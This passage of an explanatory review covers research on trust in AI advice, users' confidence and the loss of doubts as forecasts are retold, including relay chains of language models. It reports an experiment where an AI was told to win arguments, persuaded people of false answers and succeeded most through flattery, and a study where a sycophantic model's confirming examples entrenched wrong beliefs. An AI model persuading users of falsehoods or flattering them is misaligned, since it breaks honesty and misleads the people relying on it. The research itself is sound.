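Feedback made a large difference. Without it, the AI's record had no detectable effect, and the gap between 38% and 48% could be due to chance. Even with feedback, 61% of the unsure participants followed an AI they had just seen fail four times in a row. Not all of that 61% reflects trust, because the researchers estimated that about 40% of unsure participants would have switched by chance, compared with about 3% of those who were sure of their answers.

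Some participants noticed the AI's errors but kept following its advice. In the second experiment, which gave no feedback, participants followed the AI in 83% of early disagreements when it was always right and 53% when it was always wrong, so they resisted some of the false claims. But they did not become more sceptical of the AI, and on the last question they followed it as often as people with a reliable advisor did. In the first experiment, participants with feedback rated the always-wrong AI's reliability at 2.5 out of 7, yet most of them still took its advice at the end.

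Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in AI starts high and is lost rather than gained. That fits the experiments with unsure participants, who followed the AI about 90% of the time without any evidence that it was reliable. It fits the third experiment less well, because a reliable AI persuaded 38% of participants who had no feedback and 67% of those who had seen its answers confirmed. Seeing the AI succeed seems to have increased trust in it. People who are already sure of their own answer may need that proof before they change it.

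A fourth experiment compared GPT-5 with human advisors. The researchers recruited adults online, gave all the decision-makers feedback, and referred to every advisor only as "an advisor". Across all conversations, decision-makers ended up with the AI's assigned answer 83% of the time and the human advisor's 65% of the time. These figures include conversations where the advisor agreed with the decision-maker from the start. On the last question, where the advisor always disagreed, decision-makers adopted the AI's answer about 71% of the time and the human's about 48%.

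A good record made the AI more persuasive but had no clear effect for human advisors. On the last question, the AI persuaded 90% of participants if it had always been right and 55% if it had been right half the time. For human advisors, the figures were 51% and 45%, a difference that could be chance. Many human advisors could not explain why their assigned answer was right, even when it was. Human advisors made false statements in 35% of conversations where they defended a true answer, compared with about 5% for the AI. Participants who heard a bad argument for a correct answer may have given the advisor little credit for being right.

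The AI's advantage probably came more from what it wrote than from its status as an AI. Its messages were about four times as long as the human advisors', and it used mathematics in 59% of conversations, compared with 13% for the humans. Nearly everyone who talked to the AI guessed what it was, so the effect of status is hard to isolate in that group. But about half of the people with a human advisor wrongly believed they were talking to an AI, and they were no easier to persuade than those who guessed correctly.

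Arguments also seem to matter. In the third experiment, conversations persuaded 42% of participants and one-line hints persuaded 17%, as Yaniv's explanation predicts, since only a conversation gives people access to the advisor's reasons. But reasons also helped the AI persuade people of false answers. Arguing for the truth gave it an advantage only with people who held their opinions firmly. The researchers' statistical model put that advantage at about 17 percentage points for a participant with 90% confidence and almost nothing for one with 50%. A taste for careful thinking protected people, but knowledge of the subject did not.

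Jones and colleagues did not vary how confident the AI sounded, so their results do not show how much its tone contributed. In the transcripts, flattery predicted success better than any other tactic, including when it came in the AI's first message, while appeals to authority were associated with failure. Flattery may work partly by showing respect for the recipient. *Trust is a two way street* argues that people are more willing to follow advisors who show trust in them, although an advisor's trust has little to do with whether the advice is accurate. Without an experiment that randomly assigns flattery, it remains uncertain why flattery predicted success.

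Several features of the study's design probably made people easier to persuade. Participants earned nothing extra for correct answers, most were students at one American university, and the AI was instructed to win the argument. An ordinary assistant makes mistakes less often and doesn't usually defend them on purpose. But ordinary users lack the immediate, reliable feedback that made participants more careful. The analyst, for example, will not know next year's pump orders for a year, and by then a cancelled contract or a price change may have made it impossible to tell whether the forecast was bad.

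### Fact-checkers who should have trusted the AI more

In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026), 1,501 participants each judged whether 30 statements based on Wikipedia were true. Next to each statement, they saw GPT-4o's probability that it was true, which the researchers had calibrated. Participants could search the web, saw the correct answer after each statement and earned bonuses for accuracy.

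Participants were right 73.5% of the time, and would have been right 73.3% of the time if they had simply copied the AI. When the AI gave a probability of 50%, they got 62% of the statements right, so their own research was useful. But when the AI gave a probability below 33% or above 69%, they would have done better to follow it every time.

People can underuse good advice because they trust the advisor too little or because they trust themselves too much. To separate these, Agarwal and colleagues estimated how participants combined the AI's probability with their own evidence. In a simple version of the model, which works with the logarithm of the odds, the result was:

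log odds of final judgment = 0.8 × log odds from the AI + 1.6 × log odds from own evidence

If the two sources are independent and each is calibrated, both weights should be 1. Suppose the AI says a statement has an 80% chance of being true, while the participant's own search, correctly interpreted, points to 30%. For simplicity, assume that true and false statements are equally common. The AI's odds are 4 to 1 in favour and the participant's are 3 to 7, which multiply to 12 to 7, or a 63% chance that the statement is true. With the weights people actually used, the answer is 44%, so they would reject a statement that the combined evidence supports.

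Most of the problem was therefore overconfidence in their own research. Among the statements that participants called definitely false, 29% were true. Correcting this overconfidence would have raised accuracy by an estimated 1.7 percentage points, while correcting their slight neglect of the AI would have added only 0.1. (These estimates assume that all participants combined evidence in the same way.)

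Professionals may make the opposite mistake. In an earlier study using the same kind of model, radiologists gave the AI a weight of only 0.26 and their own evidence a weight of 0.87. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that experts know their own abilities fairly well but distrust outside advice, while amateurs overrate themselves and are more open to it. An organisation trying to correct underuse of AI would need to train each group differently. Telling the fact-checkers that the AI was more reliable than they thought would have made little difference.

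Discounting a model's advice lowers people's accuracy more as models improve. Agarwal and colleagues used their results to predict how people would do on the same task with GPT-5.6 Sol, a frontier model in mid-2026. With web access, the model got 86.4% of the statements right on its own. If people saw its probabilities and made the final decision themselves, the predicted accuracy was 83.0%. This prediction assumes that people would respond to a given probability from the new model as they did to the same probability from GPT-4o.

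### How people can trust AI both too much and too little

The two experiments measured different things. Jones and colleagues counted how often an AI changed people's minds, including when it was wrong. Agarwal and colleagues tested whether people gave calibrated probabilities appropriate weight. Both results can be true, even of the same person, because someone can give bad advice too much weight and good advice too little.

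The fact-checkers' formula suggests how this could happen. It gives double weight to a person's own evidence, which has no effect when the person has none. If the AI says 80%, that person ends up at 75% and accepts its verdict. Under this formula, people are stubborn when they have their own evidence and compliant when they don't, regardless of whether the AI's particular answer is reliable.

The results from Jones and colleagues fit this pattern. Conversations with the AI persuaded 84% of participants when they felt very unsure about the last question, and 42% when they were sure of a correct answer. But applying the fact-checkers' formula to students in another experiment is an inference. The experiments also differed in that the fact-checkers saw a number and could look things up, while the students faced a fluent opponent and were told not to use outside sources. A one-line hint, the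 closest thing in Jones and colleagues' work to a bare probability, was far less persuasive than a conversation.

In the pump example, the outcome would depend a lot on who used the model. A new analyst with no view of their own might accept a bad forecast, and is also more likely to have asked the model for one. A sales veteran with a firm view might discount even a good forecast.

### When the AI answers first

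In standard advice experiments, participants give their own estimate before they see any advice. Many people who use AI instead ask the model before they have thought about the answer, so its reply is the first estimate they see.

Jones and colleagues followed the usual order and had participants answer all 30 questions before talking to the AI. Agarwal and colleagues showed the AI's probability from the start, without asking for a first estimate. To measure its influence, they ran a second experiment in which people judged some statements with the AI's probabilities, with 72.3% accuracy, and others without them, with 68.9% accuracy. The participants still underused the AI's confident predictions, so seeing an AI's answer first does not always make people defer to it.

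A search link on the screen and a bonus for accuracy encouraged these participants to do their own research. They reported using outside sources for 64% of the statements in the main experiment. They spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI called it certainly true than when the AI gave it a 50% chance of being true. This reduced effort lowered the quality of their evidence only modestly. In an office with no search link and no bonus, a confident first answer might stop people from doing any research, but this experiment cannot show how often that happens.

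In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) showed 278 people descriptions of four products on Amazon, followed by an AI summary of customer reviews and a selection of the reviews themselves. Half the participants saw the summary first and half saw the reviews first. The researchers also rewrote some of the summaries to be negative instead of positive, so that the summaries and reviews sometimes disagreed.

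The AI summary had more influence when it came before the reviews. The reviews had about the same influence in either position, and they could overturn an impression created by the summary, but the summary could not overturn one created by the reviews. Participants consistently rated the reviews as more helpful, even when the summary had affected them more. People may therefore be poor judges of how much an early AI answer has shaped their opinion.

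This experiment tested the order in which people saw two outside sources. It could not show the effect of thinking for yourself before asking an AI, because every participant rated the product from its description before seeing either source. It also measured attitudes toward dog leashes and bin bags, and there is no correct answer to compare those attitudes with.

Yaniv et al. came closer to testing the effect of having no opinion. They asked people to estimate the calories in various foods with the help of other people's estimates. Some participants knew which food it was and could form their own estimate first, while others saw only the estimates. Those who saw only the estimates weighed them more evenly and were more accurate, because they were not swayed by a guess of their own.

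That result came from several independent human opinions, whose errors partly cancel out. A user who asks one model and has no opinion of their own is just as open to influence but has nothing to average. This openness helps when the model is right, because the user won't adjust a good answer toward a worse guess, but it leaves the user without an earlier estimate that might make a confidently wrong answer look odd. Experiments that begin by asking for a first estimate probably understate how much of a model's answer such a user will accept.

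## How AI advice changes the user's own confidence

The manager who reads the pump memo sees how confident the analyst sounds, but doesn't see the model's 90%. If using the model has made the analyst more confident, everyone further along the chain gets a more confident account.

AI advice can change how sure the analyst is of the current forecast and how sure they are of their own judgment, including on the next forecast, which they may make without the model. Adopting a good answer gives the analyst reason to be more confident in that answer, but usually not in their own judgment.

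### Forty predictions beside a confident AI

Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) measured both kinds in *As Confidence Aligns*. Their 270 participants read eight facts about a person, such as age, occupation and weekly working hours, then predicted whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year and rated their confidence from 51% to 100%. They made 40 predictions alone, 40 with an AI and then 40 more alone. The AI was right on 32 of its 40 questions (80%) and its stated confidence averaged 80.4%, so it was almost perfectly calibrated overall. Without its help, participants were right about 64% of the time.

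In the middle stage, participants gave their own prediction and confidence before they saw the AI's, so any influence the AI had on a rating came from earlier questions. Li and colleagues measured how much the gap between each participant's average confidence and the AI's 80.4% had shrunk since the first stage. The table gives this shrinkage in standard deviations.

| Stage | All participants | Without feedback | With feedback |
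|---|---|---|---|
| Working with the AI | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.32 |
| Alone again afterwards | 0.30 | 0.41 | 0.18 (could be chance) |

These effects were small to medium. They were weaker among the half of participants who learned after each question whether they had been right, probably because the feedback showed them their own accuracy, which was well below 80% for most.

The AI's role made no detectable difference to how participants' confidence changed. For a third of them, the AI was an advisor. For another third, the program used whichever prediction had higher confidence, the person's or the AI's. The rest only watched the AI decide, and their confidence changed too.

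A well-calibrated AI can make its users worse calibrated, because they pick up its confidence but not its accuracy. If someone is right 64% of the time, moving from 70% to 76% sure doubles their overconfidence from 6 points to 12. In the middle stage, 201 of the 270 participants were overconfident but less sure than the AI, so any movement towards the AI's confidence made their calibration worse. Such movement improved calibration for the 25 who were overconfident and surer than the AI.

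The result is different for answers that people took from the AI. Among participants who had the AI as an advisor, average confidence differed from the AI's by 3 points for the final decision, compared with 8 points for the first. About 88% of those final decisions agreed with the AI, which was right 80% of the time, so roughly 80% confidence in them was about appropriate. If the analyst had adopted 163 as the answer, along with a well-calibrated confidence of 90%, the memo would have been accurate.

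The experiment had no group that made all 120 predictions without an AI, so practice alone may have raised some people's confidence. Li and colleagues point out that some participants whose confidence started above the AI's became less confident, which a general rise in confidence would not explain. But their confidence might have fallen anyway, because people with unusually high scores on a first measurement tend to score closer to the average on a second one.

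### The same drift between people

Li and colleagues got the idea from research on pairs of people, whose confidence also converges. *How trait confidence and communication shape dyadic decision outcomes and confidence matching* (Blanchard, Aidman and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic experiment. Two people answer a question separately, each sees the other's answer and confidence, and the computer takes the more confident answer as the pair's decision. Over many rounds, their stated confidence becomes more similar than that of people who work alone. Similar confidence gives both people a fair share of influence, which works well if they are equally able, but it hides which of them is more likely to be right if they aren't.

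When two partners' confidence converges, the less confident partner's usually rises by more than the other's falls, and pairs often end up more confident than individuals without being more accurate. Blanchard and colleagues had 105 pairs answer general knowledge questions and found that confidence also converged in ordinary conversation, without any numbers on a screen. An analyst who discusses the forecast with a colleague before writing the memo may therefore become more confident in it for no good reason.

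People can sound surer without feeling surer. Friedemann, Bang and Yeung, in *Normative and Informational Confidence Matching*, separated the two in experiments with 29 and 59 participants, who judged, for example, which of two boxes held more dots. Each believed their two partners were earlier participants, but a computer generated them. Both partners were about 80% accurate, but one averaged 67% confidence and the other 92%. Participants stated 4.5 to 7.5 points more confidence when paired with the surer partner. That is about as large as the gap between their confidence when right and when wrong, which was around 5 points.

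To test whether people really felt surer, the researchers sometimes offered them an easier version of the picture before the final choice. People who felt surer should decline it more often. In one version of the task, participants got no feedback and earned more for reporting their confidence honestly, as measured by the Brier score. Those with the surer partner tended to decline the second look more often, but the difference was not statistically reliable in either experiment. In the other version, participants got feedback and the more confident answer counted for the pair. They stated higher confidence with the surer partner but were no less keen to look again, which suggests that they had changed only the confidence they reported, not how sure they felt.

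When an analyst writes "very likely" in a memo after consulting an AI model, a reader can't tell whether the analyst feels surer or has only picked up the model's way of talking.

### Fewer people say "I don't know"

A chain doesn't start if the first person admits to having no answer. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, by Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, reports five experiments on how AI affects whether people admit this. The 3,132 participants were asked six questions about visual details in films, such as a character's hairstyle or the colour of a turtle, and could always decline to answer. Some could ask an AI for help. In the last experiment, the AI's answer appeared automatically, much as summaries now do in search engines.

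The researchers chose questions that they expected their model, Step 3.5 Flash, to get wrong, and it almost always did. Stronger models (GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6) often answered the same questions correctly, though all three failed on the hardest one, about the vehicle a character drives. The accuracy figures below therefore apply to people advised by a model that was almost always wrong, and don't show the usual effect of AI advice.

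| Experiment | "I don't know", no AI | "I don't know", with AI | Right, no AI | Right, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a, live AI | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b, recorded AI answers | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2, no stakes | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2, with stakes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3, no stakes | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3, with stakes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4, automatic advice, no stakes | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
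| 4, automatic advice, with stakes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

Because access to the AI was assigned at random, the drop in correct answers means that some people gave up answers they would have got right without the AI.

Participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining, so answering made sense financially only if they had more than a 50% chance of being right. In the second experiment, people with the AI got 17% of questions right and about 81% wrong, and lost an average of about 38 cents over the six questions, compared with about 8 cents for people without it.

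Financial stakes made people more careful with the AI. In the second experiment, they consulted it on 4.9 of the six questions instead of 5.4, and they were right more often. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that stakes would also make people say "I don't know" more often, with a smaller increase when the AI was available. Stakes had little effect on "I don't know" answers in the second experiment, and in the third they increased them by a similar amount with and without the AI.

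Only the second experiment measured confidence, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| | Confidence, no AI | Confidence, with AI |
|---|---|---|
| No stakes | 29.6 | 75.9 |
| With stakes | 37.7 | 73.5 |

Without the AI or stakes, people rated their confidence at about 30 and were right 28% of the time. With the AI, they rated it at 76 and were right 10% of the time. The comparison is rough because the question didn't define the scale as a probability, but on any reading of the scale, 76 is too high for answers that were nearly all wrong. Asking for the rating may also have changed how people answered. Only 17% of answers in the group without AI or stakes were "I don't know", compared with 32% to 44% in the other experiments, perhaps because people felt freer to guess when they could report low confidence.

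Marcoccia and colleagues argue that people can't have been delegating sensibly when their use of "I don't know" collapsed, because the advice was wrong. But participants had no way of knowing that the researchers had picked questions the AI would fail. Someone whose usual assistant handles film trivia well has some reason to be 76% sure of its answer, and that figure might have been reasonable for one of the stronger models. The researchers acknowledge that they haven't tested whether people also stop saying "I don't know" when the advice is usually correct.

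Other experiments with wrong advice found similar effects. Marcoccia and colleagues describe work by Shaw and Nave (2026), who secretly varied an AI's accuracy. Participants who consulted the AI when it was wrong became less accurate and more confident, and neither incentives nor time pressure removed the pattern. In the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, an AI that had been right four times in a row moved participants' confidence towards its fifth answer by about 45 points more than chance, and by 46 points when that answer was false.

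### Who gains self-confidence from advice

When someone gives a confidence rating of 76 to an answer that came from an AI, the rating could reflect confidence in their own knowledge or in the AI's. Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025) measured the two separately in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*. Participants planned four events, including a staff retreat and a camping trip. Before and after planning each one, they rated their confidence in their own planning and in the AI's information on a scale from 1 to 7. The advice was a fixed text that the researchers had generated with GPT-4.

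The effect on self-confidence differed between the two experiments. In the first, 200 people chose whether to see the advice, and they asked for it on 81% of the events. Those who declined it gained more confidence in themselves, while those who asked for it gained confidence in the AI. In the second, the researchers randomly assigned 300 people either to receive advice on the two middle events or to work alone throughout. Confidence in the AI again rose among people who saw its advice, and Colombatto and colleagues report that the advice also raised self-confidence.

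The disagreement is probably due in part to whether people chose to go without help. People who turn down help and then manage without it have some evidence that they didn't need it, and they may also want to justify their decision. Neither reason to feel more confident applies to people who went without help by chance.

The evidence for a boost in self-confidence in the second experiment is also weaker than it sounds. Average self-confidence did not differ between people with and without advice (p = .999). The claim rests on an interaction that only just reached significance (p = .042), in which self-confidence before the task predicted self-confidence after it less strongly with advice (slope 0.68) than without (0.79). Taken at face value, these slopes mean that someone who began one standard deviation below average ended 0.11 standard deviations higher with advice than without, and someone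 who began one above average ended 0.11 lower. Advice seems to have slightly narrowed the gap between unsure and sure planners rather than raised self-confidence in general.

The effect also did not last. On the final event, which everyone planned alone, people who had earlier received advice were no more confident in themselves than the others. In the income experiment, the change in confidence continued after the AI's advice stopped. People in that experiment saw 40 confidence figures on one repetitive task, while the planners saw two pieces of advice without confidence figures, each about a different kind of event.

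The researchers had also removed important steps from the advice to see whether anyone would notice. In the second experiment, plans made with advice covered 56% of the steps in a model plan, compared with 44% for plans made without it. But the advised plans included only 18% of the removed steps, compared with 25% for the unaided plans. Advice made plans fuller, but the advised plans tended to have the same gaps, so a manager who compared two of them could easily mistake a shared gap for agreement that nothing was missing.

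### Imitation, fluency and borrowed knowledge

Researchers have proposed several reasons why advice changes a user's confidence. They predict different things, but the experiments can separate them only in part.

| Experiment | Advisor's stated confidence | Group without advice | What participants rated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | One level, averaging 80% | No | Own answer before advice, final answer after it |
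| Friedemann and colleagues | Two levels, 67% and 92% | No | Own answer before seeing the partner's |
| Marcoccia and colleagues, second experiment | No figure | Yes | The answer they submitted |
| Colombatto and colleagues, second experiment | No figure | Yes | Own planning and the AI's information, before and after |

Li and colleagues favour the explanation that people imitate the confidence around them, often without noticing. If they are right, a hesitant AI should make its users less confident, which would be useful when users are overconfident. Testing this requires an AI that gives the same answers at different levels of confidence, but Li and colleagues used only one level. Friedemann and colleagues compared two levels and found the difference expected from imitation, but their participants thought their partners were human.

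Agreement with the AI could produce much the same result in the income experiment, where the AI confirmed people's first answer on at least 69% of questions. Someone who gets no feedback but keeps matching an assistant that seems capable may conclude that they are good at the task. Similarly, judges in experiments by Schultze and colleagues grew more confident when advice was close to their own estimate. Feedback should weaken both this effect and imitation, so the weaker result with feedback doesn't distinguish between them.

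According to the fluency explanation, a smooth, complete answer feels like knowledge and cuts short the doubt that would otherwise lead people to say "I don't know". This fits the film experiments, where the AI gave no confidence figure for people to imitate. But Marcoccia and colleagues didn't include clumsy or hesitant answers for comparison. They accept that people may instead have trusted the AI, or found it easier to commit to an answer when they had one to hand.

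People may also mistake the tool's knowledge for their own. Fisher, Goddu and Keil (2015) found that searching the internet led people to overrate how well they could explain things, and Colombatto and colleagues suggest that the same happens with AI. Colombatto and colleagues' results support only a weak version of this, since participants also gave the AI credit and felt no more capable once they no longer had it. The lasting change in the income experiment is hard to explain this way, because the AI showed only a prediction and a percentage, so people had little knowledge to mistake for their own.

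An AI can also raise a user's confidence by supplying one-sided evidence. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) reports an experiment in which people tried to discover a hidden rule about sequences of numbers. The rule was that all the numbers were even. Suppose a user guesses that each number is two more than the last. An assistant built to be helpful might offer 8, 10, 12, which fits both the guess and the true rule, so the user becomes more confident in the wrong guess. Participants who saw random sequences of even numbers found the rule 29.5% of the time, nearly five times as often as those who used an ordinary GPT model, even though every example the model gave was valid. An analyst who asks a model why pump orders will keep rising might likewise get a list of true reasons and become too confident in the forecast.

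If borrowed knowledge is part of the problem, making people explain things themselves should help them notice what they don't know. *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides, 2026) compared three ways of learning with a language model in a study of 85 people. Explaining the material to their future selves brought people's perceived understanding closest to their actual understanding, but it also took more mental effort. Guided hints produced the largest learning gains.

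## What happens to doubts when advice is retold

In the pump example, the analyst and the manager each left out reasons and doubts when they passed on the forecast. Both were doing their jobs, because a summary that kept every reason and doubt would be about as long as the original.

### Uncertainty absorption

*Organizations* (March and Simon, 1993), a classic of management theory first published in 1958, uses the term "uncertainty absorption" for when someone draws a conclusion from a body of evidence and passes on the conclusion instead of the evidence. If a buyer reads 40 supplier reports and writes "steel prices will rise in spring", the uncertainty in those reports still exists, but the buyer's colleagues can no longer see it.

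Passing on a single figure saves a lot of effort. A director who sets 30 budgets can't study the evidence behind 30 forecasts, and may lack the training to judge it. A single figure also helps departments coordinate. If purchasing, staffing and production all plan for 155 pumps, their plans fit together even if 155 turns out to be wrong.

Summarising evidence also gives power to whoever writes the summary. A director who receives only a figure can disbelieve it but can rarely check it, so the summariser largely decides what the organisation treats as fact. March and Simon were thinking mainly of people who deal with the evidence directly. An analyst who passes on a model's forecast has the same power without having seen much of the evidence, because the model had already turned it into a number. The director may wrongly assume that the analyst could defend the figure.

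*The Transmission of Reliable and Unreliable Information* (Graeber, Noy and Roth, 2025) gives several examples of doubts that disappeared when information was retold. A RAND review of the 2002 US intelligence estimate on Iraqi weapons found that the executive summary left out several of the report's qualifiers, and that the conclusions became more certain as the draft went up the chain of command. The "4% rule" for retirement savings comes from a 1994 paper whose author warned against extrapolating from his data. He was later surprised at how quickly people had dropped the warning.

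Such cases can't show how common the problem is, because people rarely write retrospectives about caveats that reached the right person. They also don't show whether the doubts were more likely to be lost than the claims.

### Forecasts retold by voice message

Graeber and colleagues tested both points in online experiments with more than 5,000 participants. They first circulated the results as *Lost in Transmission* (2024). In the main experiment, 540 people in the US listened to two roughly one-minute forecasts, one about house prices in an unnamed city and one about revenue at an unnamed retailer. They then recorded a voice message retelling each forecast.

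The researchers independently varied each forecast's direction and reliability. For some participants, the reliable and unreliable versions differed only in phrases such as "definitely" versus "possibly", or "I am highly confident" versus "I am not at all confident". For others, the unreliable speaker also hesitated, cited poor sources and admitted having no relevant credentials. The two methods gave very similar results.

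Retellers had a financial reason to retell the messages faithfully. One in ten became eligible for a $20 bonus, and they were more likely to get it the more closely their message's effect on listeners' beliefs matched the original's. Another 1,510 people listened to either originals or retellings. They estimated what would happen to prices or revenue, what the forecaster had predicted, and how likely that prediction was to be roughly right.

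Nearly all the retellers passed on the prediction, but most left out how reliable it was. Depending on who coded the transcripts, 87% to 95% contained the prediction and only 30% to 45% contained anything about reliability, counting even a single "might". Even in the messages that ran to 200 or 300 words, longer than the originals, the coders all found reliability information in only about 20%. Retellers mostly used the extra words for the forecaster's arguments.

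To measure how much this mattered, Graeber and colleagues compared listeners' beliefs:

loss = 1 − (gap in beliefs after a retelling / gap in beliefs after the original)

People who heard the original reliable forecast rated it 1.18 standard deviations more reliable than people who heard the unreliable one rated theirs. After one retelling, the gap shrank to 0.12, a loss of about 90%. For the prediction itself, the gap between forecasts of a rise and a fall shrank from 1.37 to 0.88, a loss of about 35%.

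Messages that left out reliability altogether explained only 30% to 50% of the difference between the two losses. The rest came from messages that kept at least one sign of reliability but dropped others. A memo that includes "probably" once may therefore still give a poor idea of how unreliable the original was.

### Strong and weak forecasts become alike

Losing information about reliability can make a claim seem weaker as well as stronger. After a retelling, listeners rated reliable forecasts as less reliable and unreliable ones as more reliable, by about the same amount. The average rating therefore hardly changed, even though the researchers told listeners whether they were hearing an original or a retelling.

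Among people who heard the original forecasts, reliable ones changed beliefs about prices and revenue roughly twice as much as unreliable ones. Retelling cut the influence of the reliable forecasts by about half and left that of the unreliable ones almost unchanged, so the two ended up with about the same influence.

The unreliable forecasts kept their influence when retold because two effects cancelled out. Listeners got a vaguer version of the prediction, which weakened its effect, but they also missed the warnings about it, which strengthened its effect. With reliable forecasts, the vaguer prediction and the missing assurances both weakened the effect. Averaged over all the forecasts, retellings moved beliefs about 30% less than the originals did.

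For the pump forecast, this suggests that a director who reads a bare "155" may treat it as moderately reliable rather than certain. If the model was overconfident, leaving out its 90% could even bring the director's trust closer to the right level. But the director would trust a wild guess from the same model about as much, because it would also appear as a bare figure. The experiment may also understate how much a director would trust the page, because its listeners heard strangers, while the director is reading the work of the company's own planning team.

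### Numbers get lost too

Most retellers left out the confidence level even when it was stated as a number. In a further experiment, Graeber and colleagues added figures for the predicted change (8% or 10%) and the confidence level (10% or 90%). About half of the 181 retellers now said something about reliability, but only about a quarter repeated the confidence figure, compared with about 45% who repeated the predicted change.

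The loss of reliability information was still 89%. People who heard the originals found the numbers very informative. Their reliability ratings for the two kinds of forecast were 44 points apart on a 100-point scale, compared with 30 in the main experiment, so omitting the number lost more information. A model that reports "90%" gives its first user better information than one that says "very likely", but the advantage disappears if that user leaves the number out of a memo.

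### Why retellers leave reliability out

Graeber and colleagues found little support for three possible explanations of why people leave out how reliable information is. They tested whether people think reliability is unimportant, find it hard to put into words, or have forgotten it.

Retellers considered reliability important. Asked how much each kind of information would improve their chances of a bonus, they rated the prediction at 71% and its reliability at 68% on average. In a separate experiment, the researchers paid 501 people for conveying the content of the original, and told half of them explicitly that the prediction and its reliability counted equally. The loss was still about twice as large for reliability information as for the prediction.

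They also didn't find reliability hard to express. Another 97 people chose whether their bonus depended on how well they conveyed the prediction or its reliability, and 62% chose reliability. Almost everyone then passed on what they had chosen.

After recording their messages, retellers could still tell reliable forecasts from unreliable ones as well as people who had just heard the forecasts. They remembered how reliable the forecasts were, but this had not come to mind while they were talking.

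Reminders made a large difference. In the last of these experiments, 244 retellers had to confirm before each recording that both kinds of information counted, and then saw a reminder in large red letters while they spoke. The table compares this version with the others.

| Version | Messages mentioning reliability | Loss of the prediction | Loss of reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main experiment | 30–45% | 35% | 90% |
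| With numbers | about 50% | 13% (could be chance) | 89% |
| Paid for conveying the content | 30–40% | 34% | 70% |
| Paid for both, with reminders | nearly 80% | 53% | 39% |

The reminders had a drawback, because people who talked more about reliability conveyed the prediction less well. Listeners recognised the unreliable forecasts as easily from retellings as from originals, but they still underrated the reliable ones. That would be worthwhile for a company worried about acting on weak advice. The researchers added several prompts at once, so it isn't clear whether the red text alone would have been enough. A memo template with a box for "how sure are we, and why?" might work similarly, although the experiments didn't test one.

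People may not think of reliability because they are so rarely asked about it. Graeber and colleagues used a language model to search recordings of everyday British conversations and found 70,974 questions, of which only 102 asked how certain or reliable the answer was. Of the 19,863 questions about things the other person could know only second-hand, two did. Smaller cues also help. Retellers heard two forecasts, and when both contained words like "definitely" or "possibly", they were 10 percentage points more likely to mention a given forecast's reliability than when the other forecast had no such words, a relative increase of nearly half.

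A second possible reason is that doubts sound alike. People say "maybe" and "I'm quite sure" about any topic, while an argument about building permits is specific to one forecast and easier to recall. In the British recordings, statements about reliability were about 40% more similar to one another than statements of substance. This fits the explanation but is weaker evidence than the reminder experiment, because nobody varied how distinctive the doubts were.

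In the 2026 version of their paper, Graeber and colleagues report that retelling loses more than twice as much information about a claim's reliability as about the claim itself, and that it makes listeners' later decisions substantially less efficient. All the retellers spoke from memory, whereas an analyst writing a memo can reread the model's answer and revise the text, so writing might preserve more of the doubts. The analyst could also decide not to pass on a weak forecast, which the participants couldn't do.

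### When the reteller's own view replaces the evidence

The voice messages passed through one person, whereas *The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains* (Moussaïd, Brighton and Gaissmaier, 2015) followed information through 15 chains of up to ten people. The first person in each chain read media articles about the benefits and harms of triclosan, a controversial antibacterial agent, and then discussed it with the second in an open conversation. The second talked to the third, and so on.

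Across all the chains, the risk of losing a given point was highest in the first two steps and then settled at about 20% per step. In one typical chain, the first conversation contained 30 separate points. Thirteen came up in the next conversation and three reached the end, all distorted. Two points that participants had added along the way also reached the end.

The messages in different chains also became less alike. At the first position, an average of 53% of the points in one chain's message were missing from another's, and by the tenth the average was 87%. This could make false corroboration harder to notice in an organisation, because two managers who heard the same forecast through different colleagues might describe it so differently that they seem to have separate sources.

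Moussaïd and colleagues classed each sentence as positive, negative or neutral about triclosan. Later retellings contained fewer sentences of every kind, but positive ones disappeared faster, so the share of negative ones rose. Participants who were more worried about triclosan tended to drop the reassuring points and add to the alarming ones, and less worried participants tended to do the reverse.

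That link was modest, with a correlation of 0.25. The researchers also measured worry with a questionnaire after the conversation, so talking about the dangers may have made some people more worried, rather than the other way round.

Listeners moved towards the message they heard. Moussaïd and colleagues describe this with a formula much like the weight of advice:

new view = old view + s × (message − old view)

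Views run from 0 (no risk) to 1 (high risk), and a message is scored by the share of its positive and negative statements that are negative. The estimated value of s was 0.45. Someone with a view of 0.5 who hears a message that is 80% negative would move to 0.5 + 0.45 × (0.8 − 0.5), or about 0.64, and would then pass on a message that leans slightly more towards danger.

The researchers also simulated longer chains. After 50 retellings, most messages had become strongly positive or strongly negative, in line with what the simulated people initially believed. Even a neutral message in a neutral population could end at either extreme, because small random changes accumulated. The real chains had at most ten people, so these extremes are predictions of the model.

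The experiment measured how dangerous people made triclosan sound, not how sure they sounded. It still matters for stated confidence, because a reteller who has dropped the original doubts must decide how firmly to state the claim. An implementer who already believes that pump sales are booming may repeat the model's point about rising orders and forget the unsigned contracts, while a pessimist may do the opposite. The director then gets a forecast influenced by a colleague's opinion without knowing whose opinion it is.

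### When AI does the summarising

In many organisations, the manager would now ask a model to condense the memos. In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) studied what happens when models pass text to one another. Each chain had 100 relays, all using Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash. At every step, a fresh copy of the model received only the previous message and an instruction to share its important parts with the next AI agent. The researchers ran each chain 100 times.

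Ghafouri and Ferrara's first study used an invented 195-word news article about a plan to renovate libraries, in which they had marked 26 details. The final texts were only about 50 words long and kept about nine of the details on average. Most of the losses came within the first 20 relays, but the name of the city always remained. About half of the hedged language was gone after one relay. In the article, a councilman who opposed the plan warned that the budget was likely to increase, and Ghafouri and Ferrara note that such a warning can turn into a flat assertion as it is passed along.

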